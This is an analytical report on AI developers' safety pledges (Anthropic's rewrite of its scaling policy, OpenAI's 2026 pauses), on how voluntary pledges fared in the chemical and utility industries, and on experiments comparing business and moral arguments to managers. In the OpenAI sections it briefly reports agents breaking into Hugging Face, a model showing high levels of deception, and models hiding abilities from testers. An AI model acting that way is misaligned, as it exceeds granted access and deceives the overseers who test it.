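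### The case for the change

Anthropic's main argument is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer study the most advanced models. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) adds that no single company could provide some of the safeguards Anthropic had expected to need. It cites RAND, an American research organisation, which judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

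Whether a lone pause would do this depends heavily on its length. If Anthropic stopped for a few weeks, it might lose some sales, but it would be unlikely to lose its place among the leading developers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had a much longer pause in mind. He saw no plausible way to protect models against state-backed attackers in the time available without stopping development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be much the same. The argument is strong for a pause that long, provided that Anthropic's rivals really would carry on and are less careful. It doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't have kept a promise to pause for, say, up to three months.

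It also doesn't explain why the competitor clause wasn't enough, since this already let Anthropic go ahead if a careless rival was catching up. Williams and Freund reply that using the clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They think it is better to drop a promise openly than to keep one that nobody would follow. This is a fair point, but the temptation remains in version 3.0, where Anthropic can still justify a release by comparing itself with others. Version 3.0 is an improvement, though, because Anthropic now has to publish the comparison and get two bodies to approve it.

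Karnofsky's other main argument is that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would be ruinous for the company, the people who assess the model will feel pressure to find that it hasn't. They will usually be able to do so, because the evidence is rarely clear. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't establish that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models exist. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet replace a junior researcher, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective than it would like.

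The company's own history partly supports the argument. In 2025 Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards without knowing whether its models had crossed the weapons threshold. But it describes the cost of those safeguards as reasonable, and the incentive problem becomes serious only when the cost is unreasonable. Version 3.0 has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because calling a model "highly capable" can still oblige Anthropic to delay it. The company has rewritten that definition twice since February. It gave plausible explanations both times, but a company trying to avoid a delay could do the same.

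Anthropic also hoped that other companies would copy its policy and that governments would then turn the common practice into law. This partly happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to have one. However, no law makes every developer stop at the same point. Under the European code of practice, developers should proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but they decide for themselves what is acceptable.

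Karnofsky can say that he always saw it this way, since his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment recommended competitor clauses and treated voluntary promises as a step towards regulation. Anthropic's statements were less clear. In 2023 it presented the policy as unilateral and did not make the pause depend on any future law. Williams and Freund also argue that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should be pushing for regulation harder than it has.

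### The case against it

Critics of version 3.0 say that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment when keeping it becomes difficult. On this view, whether Anthropic paused always depended on whether its leaders thought a pause was a good idea, not on the thresholds.

Anthropic's policy did change what the company did. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for signs of weapons work. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, the company would not have achieved this level of protection. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and a written requirement gave people a reason to cooperate. The policy could have this effect even if it was open to revision, as long as people inside the company expected to have to meet its target.

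The critics' argument is stronger for cases where keeping the promise is expensive. The promise affected Anthropic's conduct while the company could afford to comply, and Anthropic dropped it when compliance looked ruinous. That record would be tolerable for most safety measures, but it is close to a failure for a pause pledge, which is meant to hold even when stopping is expensive.

Critics also object that people relied on the pledge. Some say that they chose jobs because of it or cited it when defending Anthropic to others, and that the company's employees told them the policy was binding. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. Private conversations are hard to check, but the published texts support the critics' account. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints", and in 2025 it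 still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. A reader who missed a footnote could easily have believed that the policy was binding. Williams and Freund, who largely accept the reasons for the change, agree that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it.

This doesn't mean Anthropic had to keep the promise whatever happened. It had said from the start that the policy would change, and someone who took a job because of the policy could have read that too. But removing the central commitment is hard to describe as incremental, and a company that knows others are relying on a promise should at least warn them early and prominently that it may not last.

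If a leading company paused because it thought its own model was too dangerous, governments would probably take notice, and that might help curb the race. A report that calls the risk unacceptable would have less effect if the company released the model anyway. Williams and Freund make this point against version 3.0 but don't give it much weight, because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They were rather negative about the new policy at first and became more positive as they studied it, but they leave open whether it will do more good than harm. They say that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. If they are right that Anthropic was unlikely to keep its earlier pledge, that is also a reason to be careful about trusting the new policy.

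### Pause terms at other companies

Few companies promised as much as Anthropic did in 2023, and four of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison had no conditions for halting development. The Future of Life Institute found that four leading companies have weakened their pause pledges, but most of those pledges were narrower than Anthropic's 2023 promise to begin with.

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development only at the Critical level. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which could take much less time than building them.

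OpenAI's competitor clause is tighter than Anthropic's 2024 clause was. It applies only after a rival's release, which outsiders can see, while Anthropic's could apply when a rival was merely on track to pass a threshold, which outsiders would struggle to verify.

Google DeepMind and Meta reached similar results in other ways. Google DeepMind can compare a model's risk with the risk competitors' models already pose, which works like a competitor clause but doesn't require the competitor to have done anything wrong. Meta's 2025 text covered only models that exceed the most capable ones available, so if a rival released an equally capable model first, Meta's model would fall outside the framework.

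These terms all protect a careful company from being the only one to stop, but they also let the least careful company free the others from their promises. If three companies are holding back equally dangerous models and one releases, the second can argue that its own model adds little to the danger, and then so can the third. Each argument might be correct, but the public still ends up with three dangerous models in circulation and three sets of safeguards to worry about.

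### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 lets us compare a written pledge to pause with actual pauses. In August, it reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. The pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face and it found that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra.

OpenAI's framework didn't clearly require this pause. It promises a halt when a model has reached Critical, and OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule this out. Anthropic's 2025 text would not have required a pause either, because it set no threshold for hacking. OpenAI also did less than its framework prescribes at Critical. It stopped one kind of training for some models, whereas the framework calls for stopping all further development of the dangerous model. If the specialists who think OpenAI's models had already reached Critical in July are right, the pause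 was both late and too narrow.

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, which triggered its promise to halt development. But the company could argue that it had already met the condition for continuing, because it had described stricter isolation and monitoring in August. Its own leaders were responsible for deciding whether those measures were adequate.

Later that month, OpenAI stopped work on GPT-6.1 Astra, which had shown high levels of deception. The framework had even less to do with this decision. It sets no level of deception at which development must stop, and it includes models hiding their abilities from testers only as a research category.

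OpenAI paused after a public embarrassment and some alarming test results, though its pledge did not clearly require it to. The pledge may still have helped, because a safety framework can lead a company to look for danger even if its pledge doesn't determine what the company does next. OpenAI tested Astra for Critical hacking ability because its framework has a category for it, and without that test the break-in might have seemed like a problem with one badly isolated experiment.

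OpenAI's August pause makes it harder to claim that a company in a close race can't stop at all. It doesn't refute Anthropic's argument about pausing alone, because OpenAI stopped only part of its training for two weeks, and Karnofsky was worried about stopping for years. Anthropic could have promised short pauses like OpenAI's without risking its position, but version 3.4 leaves them to its discretion. Anthropic's employees can still report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they like, but a decision not to pause while a careless rival is close behind usually won't be a breach.

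## What happened to voluntary pledges in other industries?

AI companies signed their first joint safety pledge in 2023, so nobody knows how such pledges hold up over a decade. American chemical manufacturers made comparable promises in 1989, and electric utilities did so in 1995. Researchers later compared the companies that joined with others in the same industry that didn't, and found that those that joined cut pollution no faster on average.

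### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the accidents of careless ones. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership.

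Members accepted ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices between them. The codes set no specific pollution targets. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste, for example, which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Each member graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any.

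In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 did by 1996. Their data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which larger plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than a typical plant of its size and product type.

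The companies that joined were dirtier than others in their line of business, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that compares each company with itself over time. Few companies joined or left during those years, which limited what this method could detect. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying the programme made members worse, and more confident that it didn't make them better.

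The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members reduced their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. Without that comparison, Responsible Care would have looked successful, and a member could still have presented its own record favourably. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by turning public attention onto the companies outside it.

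The emissions figures could have innocent explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more thoroughly than non-members, which would make them look worse by comparison. The codes also covered worker safety, transport and emergency planning, and members could have improved in those areas without lowering their emissions.

### Free riding behind a shared label

When the public judges an industry as a whole, every company gains from a better reputation, including those that did nothing to earn it. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the cost of failing to self-regulate often falls on the whole industry. A company can therefore save money by leaving the work to others, which economists call free riding.

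A shared label also makes free riders harder to spot. Without one, companies respond to public pressure in their own ways, and the differences help outsiders tell which ones are careful. Once they all belong to Responsible Care, they look alike, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Membership also protects a company after an accident, because it can say that it followed accepted practice. That protection is most useful to the companies most likely to have accidents, which would explain why dirtier ones joined.

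The association couldn't easily punish them, partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors may impose on one another. It also had less reason to try than a fishing community would, whose members go hungry if they take too many fish. A chemical company that pollutes a river suffers mostly if people find out and blame the industry. The shared resource that the association set out to protect was the industry's reputation, which it could protect by influencing public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

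### Early and late joiners among electric utilities

In the Climate Challenge, which ran from 1995 to 2000, American electric utilities promised the US Department of Energy that they would limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Each utility chose its own commitment, reported on it every year, and could leave at any time without penalty. The industry's trade association openly hoped to show that regulation was unnecessary, and the department agreed that a successful programme might remove the need for it.

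*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) compared how much carbon dioxide 132 large utilities emitted per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000. Of these, 62 had helped negotiate the terms of a voluntary programme and signed in March 1995, 21 joined later, and 49 never joined. Because companies that join a programme may differ from those that don't, the study estimated how likely each company was to join early, late or never, and used those probabilities in the comparison.

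Members as a whole did no better than non-members. When Delmas and Montes-Sancho separated early joiners from late joiners, they found that only the early joiners had significantly lower emissions than non-members.

The early joiners' advantage is hard to believe. Delmas and Montes-Sancho put the decrease at 14.1% for early joiners and 1.6% for members overall, which seem to be averages per year. In their model, a typical early joiner's emissions fall 70%, from 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996 to 0.204 in 2000, even though the industry made more than three-quarters of its electricity from fossil fuels. The model also doesn't account for what each company emitted before the programme began, so part of the gap may be older than the pledge. The early joiners had already invested more in pollution controls, so they may have been the cleaner companies all along.

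Before joining, early joiners spent more on dealing with regulators, were more often among the biggest sellers in their states, and operated in states whose politicians voted for environmental laws. Late joiners had spent less on pollution controls than even the companies that never joined.

Staying out had become embarrassing by then. Nine months after the ceremony, a non-profit put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it hadn't joined. Joining had also become safer for a company that planned to do nothing. In October 1996 the department announced that members had already pledged almost half of the cuts the United States had promised internationally, so a latecomer could assume the programme would count as a success without its help. Delmas and Montes-Sancho add that the press tends to move on to other subjects, so fewer people watch late joiners. They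 didn't measure press coverage, so this is a plausible guess.

### Adopting a policy for appearance

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave a general explanation for this kind of behaviour in 1977. An organisation needs others to regard it as legitimate, and it can often achieve this by adopting the policies and departments people expect without changing its daily work, which is known as decoupling. According to Delmas and Montes-Sancho's summary of later research, decoupling is more likely when an organisation adopts a practice to gain legitimacy than when it needs the practice to do its work. For instance, hospitals that adopted a popular system of quality management early wanted to run more efficiently, while later adopters mostly wanted to look like modern hospitals.

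In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described another way a policy can fail, which they call means-ends decoupling. An organisation does everything its policy requires but makes little progress, because the required activity has little to do with the goal. A chemical company that saved office paper would be a small example. A more worrying one would be an AI company that ran every promised test on every model, but used tests that can't detect the danger. An auditor who checked only whether the company followed its policy would find no fault.

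### Emissions targets that expired in 2020

A promise with a number and a date should be easier to enforce than a code that calls for ongoing reduction. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, examined 1,041 companies with carbon emissions targets ending in 2020. They got the targets from the CDP, a non-profit that collects companies' environmental disclosures, according to an earlier draft, *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (2023).

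Of these companies, 88 missed their targets, and another 320 (31%) had targets that disappeared. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of the airline Finnair. In 2020, Finnair didn't mention its target for that year in its financial statements. It had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

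More than three targets vanished for every one that a company was found to have missed, so counting only failures would make the record look far better than it was. The other 633 companies, about 61%, had targets that neither failed nor vanished, but this doesn't show that targets work. The study had no comparison group of companies without targets, some of the targets were modest, and the pandemic cut many companies' emissions in 2020 regardless of what they had promised.

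When companies announced these targets, press coverage of them became more favourable and their environmental ratings rose. When companies missed them, Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, press coverage, ratings or shareholder proposals on the environment. The media covered only three of the 88 failures. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary of the research from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that journalists were more likely to report an outcome when the company had disclosed it.

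Investors may have known about the failures and not cared. Later work by the same researchers suggests that investors do pay some attention to targets. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall when a company announced a target. Prices fell further if the company's disclosures were credible, and the companies whose prices fell most later cut their emissions more. Investors seem to see a serious promise as costly to the company and an empty one as harmless. The researchers suggest that companies make serious promises anyway because these benefit them once climate regulation arrives, and because some executives' pay depends on such goals.

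### Inspectors and threats

Some companies do follow through on voluntary commitments. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. They studied when facilities that committed to regulate themselves went on to comply better with the law. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

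Short and Toffel argue that close inspection and explicit threats affect an organisation's motives differently. They think an organisation that commits itself without a threat is more likely to believe in what it is doing, and that inspection helps it keep its commitment. Regulators presumably threaten facilities they already distrust, so some of the difference may come from the facilities and not from the threats.

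In the Climate Challenge, the companies under the most political pressure joined early and had lower emissions. This seems at first to conflict with the finding about inspection, but those companies faced the general prospect of a climate law, which is quite different from an enforcement agency threatening a particular plant. Even if the two findings do conflict, I would put more weight on the one about inspection, because it fits all the other evidence here.

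A government also has to be able to keep its side of a bargain. In 1995, German industry associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2005, and the government signalled that it would hold off on an energy tax. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements*, which compares cases in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, finds that companies carry out such agreements when regulators can credibly commit to the agreements' objectives. Credible commitment is harder where many institutions share power and many groups can influence policy. An American agency can't promise what Congress or the next president will do, so companies have less reason to trust the agency's promises.

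### A programme that worked

The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. King and Lenox report that the political scientist Joseph Rees studied it in detail and concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

The institute assessed its members' plants, so companies didn't grade themselves, and it usually kept the results within the industry. But twice it shared its assessment with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which could then inspect the plant itself. In one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Although the operators policed one another in private, they all knew the commission could close a plant.

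It also helped that there were few companies and that they had less reason to compete, because the government regulated the electricity business. An operator that spent a month fixing a safety problem was unlikely to lose customers to a less careful rival.

The evidence for this success is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Rees examined one industry closely but had no similar plants outside the programme to compare it with. The commission was also regulating the plants directly, which may explain some of the improvement. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who can find out what a company is really doing and have no stake in protecting it.

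Responsible Care later moved in this direction. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme that third parties would verify, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. King has a stake in that claim, but the industry did at least stop relying on members' own reports.

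### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI companies have made safety pledges in circumstances like those that produced Responsible Care. Jennifer Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they emerged only in industries that citizens and governments see as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control. Many people would say all of that about AI. But the AI industry is much smaller. Even the Seoul commitments have only twenty signatories, whereas the chemical study covered some 1,500 companies.

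Companies in a small group find it harder to hide behind a shared label. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the press named OpenAI, and researchers score the leading developers individually. A few large companies may also care enough about the industry's reputation to do more than their share. In this respect AI is closer to nuclear power than to chemicals. However, nuclear operators had little reason to compete, while AI companies compete fiercely, so a developer that free rides on its rivals' caution can take their customers as well as benefit from their reputation. The nuclear operators also had a regulator that could shut them down. Having few companies probably isn't enough without either weak competition or a regulator with that power.

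The finding that dirtier companies join seems to apply to AI too, even though the AI companies that signed first include those that publish the most safety work. A chemical company counted as dirty because of what it released, however good its paperwork was. The nearest equivalent in AI is a company whose models could do the most damage, and those companies did sign first. Like the dirtier chemical companies, they had the most to fear from a bad reputation.

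I would be more cautious about the finding on late joiners. The early White House signatories scored higher, but many of the later ones had no frontier models to apply safety measures to. Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied only 21 late joiners, and their model has the problems described above. Neither result is a good reason to dismiss a company's promise because it came late.

AI also changes faster. King and Lenox could compare a plant with others making the same product, year after year. An AI company may replace its best model several times a year and its safety framework almost as often, so a similar study would compare different products under different promises. Attention to AI safety may not have faded yet either, since the break-ins of 2026 brought it far more coverage than it had in 2023.

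But general coverage of AI doesn't guarantee that anyone will check a particular promise. The emissions targets seem to me the most useful precedent, because they went wrong for reasons unrelated to carbon. Companies got credit when they made the promise, but the outcome came years later, when few people were looking and most of those relied on the company to report it. The same could easily happen with OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research, which runs until July 2027.

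The biggest difference is that outsiders have no yearly figure for AI companies like the one for toxic releases. King and Lenox measured performance by routine emissions, which happen every day and which plants must report by law. They left out accidents because they are too rare to judge a company by. AI safety frameworks are mainly meant to prevent rare catastrophes, so a careless company could go for years without one and look just as good as a careful company.

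King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Members and non-members of Responsible Care had to report the same kinds of emissions to the government, and only this requirement made it possible to show that the program wasn't working. If an AI pledge failed in the same way today, nobody outside the companies would have the data to prove it.

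## Does a business case or a moral case persuade managers better?

Neither argument always persuades managers better. Appeals to profit worked better in one of the experiments below, and appeals to conscience or purpose worked better in several others. The results depended heavily on the audience and on whether the measure paid for itself. Field records of voluntary programmes can't settle the question, because the companies heard many arguments at once. Experiments can separate the arguments by giving different people different ones for the same measure and comparing what they do. The experiments described here concern the environment, diversity and other social causes, and none tested arguments for AI safety.

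### Raising an issue with the boss

*The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019) used three surveys and an experiment to challenge a common belief among employees that they should talk about money when they want their managers to take up a social cause.

Michigan Ross' *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money* describes a survey of 141 working adults, almost half of whom had spoken to management about an important social issue. It reports that those who had done so were most successful when they talked about morality and presented the issue as a good fit with the organisation's mission and values.

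Another survey covered 88 pairs of an employee and their manager. The employees reported whether they had argued for a cause by appealing to values, making a business case, or linking it to the company's mission. The managers rated how persuasive the employee had been and whether the organisation had then taken up the cause. Managers gave more attention, time and money to causes that employees had argued for in moral terms and linked to the mission. Economic language and moral language without that link were less effective.

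For example, a hospital nurse who wants cleaner boilers could argue that pollution is wrong, or that the hospital exists to keep people healthy and so shouldn't pollute the air its patients breathe. Mayer thinks the first argument might backfire, because it draws attention to how little boilers have to do with the hospital's work. The second argument seems to work through guilt. Managers expected to feel bad if they refused, and this explained the results better than any wish to do good.

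These surveys are weak evidence because the employees chose their own arguments. Someone who knows that her manager cares about pollution will feel freer to talk about right and wrong, and that manager might have agreed anyway. Employees may also misremember the arguments that succeeded as moral ones. The survey of pairs partly avoids this memory problem because the managers judged the outcome, but its employees still chose their own arguments.

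An experiment can avoid both. Mayer and his co-authors asked 170 adults to imagine that they were supervisors at a manufacturing company and that an employee had suggested a green technology. The participants read economic and moral arguments for it and rated how persuasive the employee was. They found the employee more persuasive when the argument was economic, which is the opposite of the earlier result.

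Mayer suggests that the participants may have answered as they thought a manager should, by focusing on profit. This is plausible, since they had no real company or budget to think about, but the experiment may also be right and the surveys misleading. Mayer and colleagues count the experiment as support for their overall hypothesis. That could be fair if linking the moral argument to the company's values made it more persuasive, though still less persuasive than the economic one. Even so, the evidence for moral language in this research comes mostly from surveys.

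### When doing good costs money

A business case is harder to make for a measure that loses money. *How to encourage business professionals to adopt sustainable practices?* (Rode, Heinz and colleagues, 2021) examines how people who have just heard a business case respond when asked to approve a measure that loses money.

In INSEAD Knowledge's *Encouraging Sustainability*, researchers describe their own study of 210 working people, whom they recruited online. The participants came from 19 countries, 71% were in the UK, and slightly more than half were managers with authority over staff, budgets or purchasing. One group watched videos and read arguments that sustainability is good for business. A second group got the argument that companies have a responsibility to society and nature. A control group got no argument.

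Everyone then answered questions about how hard it is to get businesses to act, how motivated they were, and what they intended to do at work. They also said whether they would approve environmental investments at an imaginary company. The investments differed in cost, how much they would help the company's reputation, and how much good they would do.

Compared with the other two groups, the people who had heard the responsibility argument thought businesses would be harder to engage. The researchers infer that professionals expect the business case to be more effective. But the people who heard the business case were no more motivated than the others and had no stronger intention to act. They were no more likely than the responsibility group to approve even investments that would bring in money and improve the company's reputation, where a business case should have helped most. When an investment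 cost money and did nothing for the company's reputation, their approval fell much further than the other two groups' did.

INSEAD Knowledge suggests that talk of profit crowds out people's own wish to protect the environment. A simpler explanation is that the participants had just learned that companies should go green because it is profitable, so they saw no reason for a company to do so when it wasn't.

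These results are stronger evidence against the business case than for the responsibility argument. The researchers report no gain in intentions or approval from the responsibility argument compared with no argument. Nobody in the experiment spent any money. The researchers recommend using both arguments together and being open about the trade-offs.

### Executives who already believe that responsibility pays

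Many executives may not need to hear the business case for corporate social responsibility (CSR). *Ideology and the Micro-Foundations of CSR* (Hafenbradl and Waeger, 2017) found that executives often believe it already, for reasons that have little to do with evidence. The paper attributes this belief to "fair market ideology", a tendency to see the market economy as fair and legitimate. If markets are fair, it seems natural that good conduct should be profitable. IESE Business School's *Social responsibility* (2017) adds that people who studied business, economics or law were more likely to hold this view.

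In the first of four studies, 47 executives predicted a company's financial results in a game, using information about its social performance. Those who idealised markets as fair more strongly also tended to expect responsible companies to do better. Two further studies found that idealising markets was a cause of this expectation. In the fourth study, Hafenbradl and Waeger asked 105 managers and executives how willing they were to invest in social responsibility. Those who idealised markets had more faith in the business case but felt less moral outrage about the problems the money would address. Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes Waeger as saying that the two effects cancelled out, so these managers were no more willing to invest than anyone else.

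The magazine goes further than the research when it concludes that trying to convince company leaders that responsibility pays may be a waste of time. Hafenbradl and Waeger measured what managers believed and felt, but didn't compare managers who heard a business case with managers who heard a moral case. If the two effects cancelled out, belief in the business case must have made managers more willing to invest. Without it, managers who believed markets are fair would presumably have been less willing than others.

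Executives who already accept the business case probably have little to gain from hearing it again. They seem to lack the feeling that something is wrong. It is unclear whether a moral argument could create that feeling, and Waeger says researchers still need to find out how best to engage executives' moral sentiments. Klaus Weber of Northwestern University, whom the magazine also interviewed, gives a more practical reason for inaction. He says executives often accept the general case but don't know what to do, and that a ready-made solution is much easier to adopt.

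### Dollars or trees

Only one of these studies made participants' choices cost them money. *A Dollar for a Tree or a Tree for a Dollar?* (Church, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) asked 70 American students to play the manager of a company division. The company's board had decided to plant trees, and each student could spend up to $1,000 of the division's funds on planting them.

The students received a fixed $5 plus 1% of whatever they didn't spend, and the researchers gave 1% of what they did spend to a tree-planting charity. So each student was dividing up to $10 between the charity and themselves. Half of the experiment tested the effect of the question's wording. Some students wrote down how many dollars they wanted to spend, and the others wrote down how many trees they wanted to plant. Both groups knew that a tree cost $1 on average, so they faced the same choice.

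Two weeks earlier, the students had answered a survey on how strongly they believed companies should sacrifice profits for social causes. The researchers excluded those who answered exactly in the middle and sorted the rest into supporters and sceptics. They later ran a similar experiment with 76 participants in an executive programme at a Chinese university, who had an average of nine years of management experience. These managers chose a hypothetical amount of money between 100,000 and 300,000.

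| Average amount chosen | Deciding in dollars | Deciding in trees |
|---|---|---|
| Students who supported social spending | 545 | 713 |
| Students who were sceptical of it | 501 | 474 |
| Managers who supported social spending | 134,615 | 204,545 |
| Managers who were sceptical of it | 123,600 | 139,556 |

Deciding in trees rather than dollars made supporters more generous but made no significant difference to sceptics. Among the managers, the effect is larger than it looks because nobody could choose less than 100,000. Supporters went about 105,000 above that minimum when deciding in trees, compared with 35,000 when deciding in dollars.

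The student result is fragile. It compares 16 supporters with 17 others, and the gap between them was $1.68 per student. The researchers tested only for a difference in the direction they had predicted, which gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05. Testing for a difference in either direction would give about 0.10, which most journals would not count as significant. The managers' result would pass that stricter test, but it compares only 11 supporters with 13 others, and the managers were spending hypothetical money.

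Church and colleagues also checked whether dollars had made people stingier or trees had made them more generous. They asked a new group of student supporters to decide in "within-company credits", a neutral unit. These students spent 593 on average, not significantly different from the 545 that supporters spent when deciding in dollars. This suggests that trees had made people more generous. Another group filled in both dollars and trees and spent 711, almost exactly as much as the students who had thought only about trees.

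This is some evidence against the idea that talk of money crowds out better motives, because supporters who saw a price were still generous as long as they also saw what the money would buy. However, showing people a price isn't the same as giving them a business argument. Every student had read a short business case, which said the board thought being a good corporate citizen was "good for business in the long run". The experiment therefore tested whether a reminder of the purpose adds something to a business case, and it probably did among people who already agreed with the purpose.

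### Getting a business owner to click

Luederitz, Animesh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-monetary narratives motivate businesses to engage with climate change*, used Facebook to test different stories about why business owners act on climate change. They interviewed 13 owners of small Canadian businesses who had acted on climate change, most of them for several reasons. With help from professional copy editors, they then wrote three versions of each owner's story. In the first, the owner wanted to make money or grow the business. In the second, the owner cared about the environment, the community or their children. In the third, the owner loved a challenge, wanted to excel or felt a sense of duty.

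For ten days in 2021, Facebook showed short advertisements for these stories to Canadians whose listed interests included small businesses, entrepreneurship or sustainability. The ads appeared 94,712 times, and people clicked through to the full story 540 times. The odds of a click were 54% higher for the two non-financial versions than for the financial one, with a margin of error from 9% to 117%. If each version had the same number of views, the non-financial versions got roughly six clicks per thousand views and the financial one got four.

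The stories about owners who cared about others and owners who loved a challenge did about equally well. When Luederitz and colleagues looked at other clicks, such as those on the picture or on the button that opened the rest of the text, the achievement version got about twice as many as the financial one, and the version about caring for others was no longer clearly ahead of the financial one. So the experiment is better evidence that business audiences find stories about money dull than that they respond to moral appeals. It also counted a sense of duty as achievement, though most people would call it a moral motive, which makes the effect of moral appeals harder to isolate.

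The researchers also couldn't tell who ran a business. Facebook users over 65 clicked the most, and many of them have presumably retired. Facebook's delivery system, rather than the researchers, controlled who saw which version. The researchers found that the audiences for the three versions were similar in age, but they might have differed in other ways. Since the financial argument is so common, the other stories may have attracted clicks partly because they were less familiar.

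### How the argument sounds to everyone else

The reason a company gives its managers often ends up on its website, where employees, investors and job applicants can read it. Peifer and Newman (2020), in *Making the business case for corporate social responsibility and perceived trustworthiness*, tested how these audiences react. They showed people a company's social programme with or without a business justification and asked how much they trusted the company's integrity, goodwill and ability. They ran the experiment once with online gig workers and once with American undergraduates.

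Both times, the business justification made people judging as employees trust the company's goodwill less and people judging as investors trust its ability more. It made no difference to consumers. This is a problem for a company that has to please both its staff and its investors. It could give them different justifications, but each group would probably find out what the other had heard.

For an experiment with 3,000 people, Stephan Meier and Lea Cassar recruited gig workers through an online marketplace. According to Columbia Business School, they found that workers value sincere social initiatives but respond negatively when a company uses them in a calculated way to increase profits. Researchers at Bowling Green State University concluded from a review of 61 studies that employees seem to make up their own minds about a company's motives (*The hidden factor behind corporate social responsibility*).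 If so, a company can't avoid the problem just by choosing its words carefully.

Some of the largest experiments on justifications concern diversity. *The Business Case for Diversity Backfires* (Georgeac and Rattan, 2023) first used a computer model to classify what the 500 largest American companies say about it. About 78% gave a business reason, usually that people from different backgrounds bring different skills and so improve results. Fewer than 5% said diversity was right or fair.

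They then ran five online experiments with about 2,500 people, including LGBTQ+ professionals, women looking for jobs in science and engineering, and African American students. Each person read a company statement that gave either a business reason or a fairness reason, and said how much they expected to belong there and whether they would want to join. The business reason made people from these groups expect to belong less, which made them less interested in the job. They worried that the company would judge them by stereotypes. Results for white and male participants were mixed.

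*The hidden dangers of the business case for diversity*, by Georgeac and Rattan, reports that in some of the experiments, a third group read a statement that the company valued diversity, with no reason given. This statement worked best. Even the fairness reason made people worry slightly more about stereotypes than giving no reason did, though the increase was less than half as large as with the business reason.

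These results probably don't carry over well to safety. Applicants who read a business case for diversity learn that their race or sex is useful to the company, which they understandably dislike, but a business case for protecting a model against thieves isn't about the reader. The participants were also job seekers and students, and a manager who controls a budget has concerns other than whether she would fit in.

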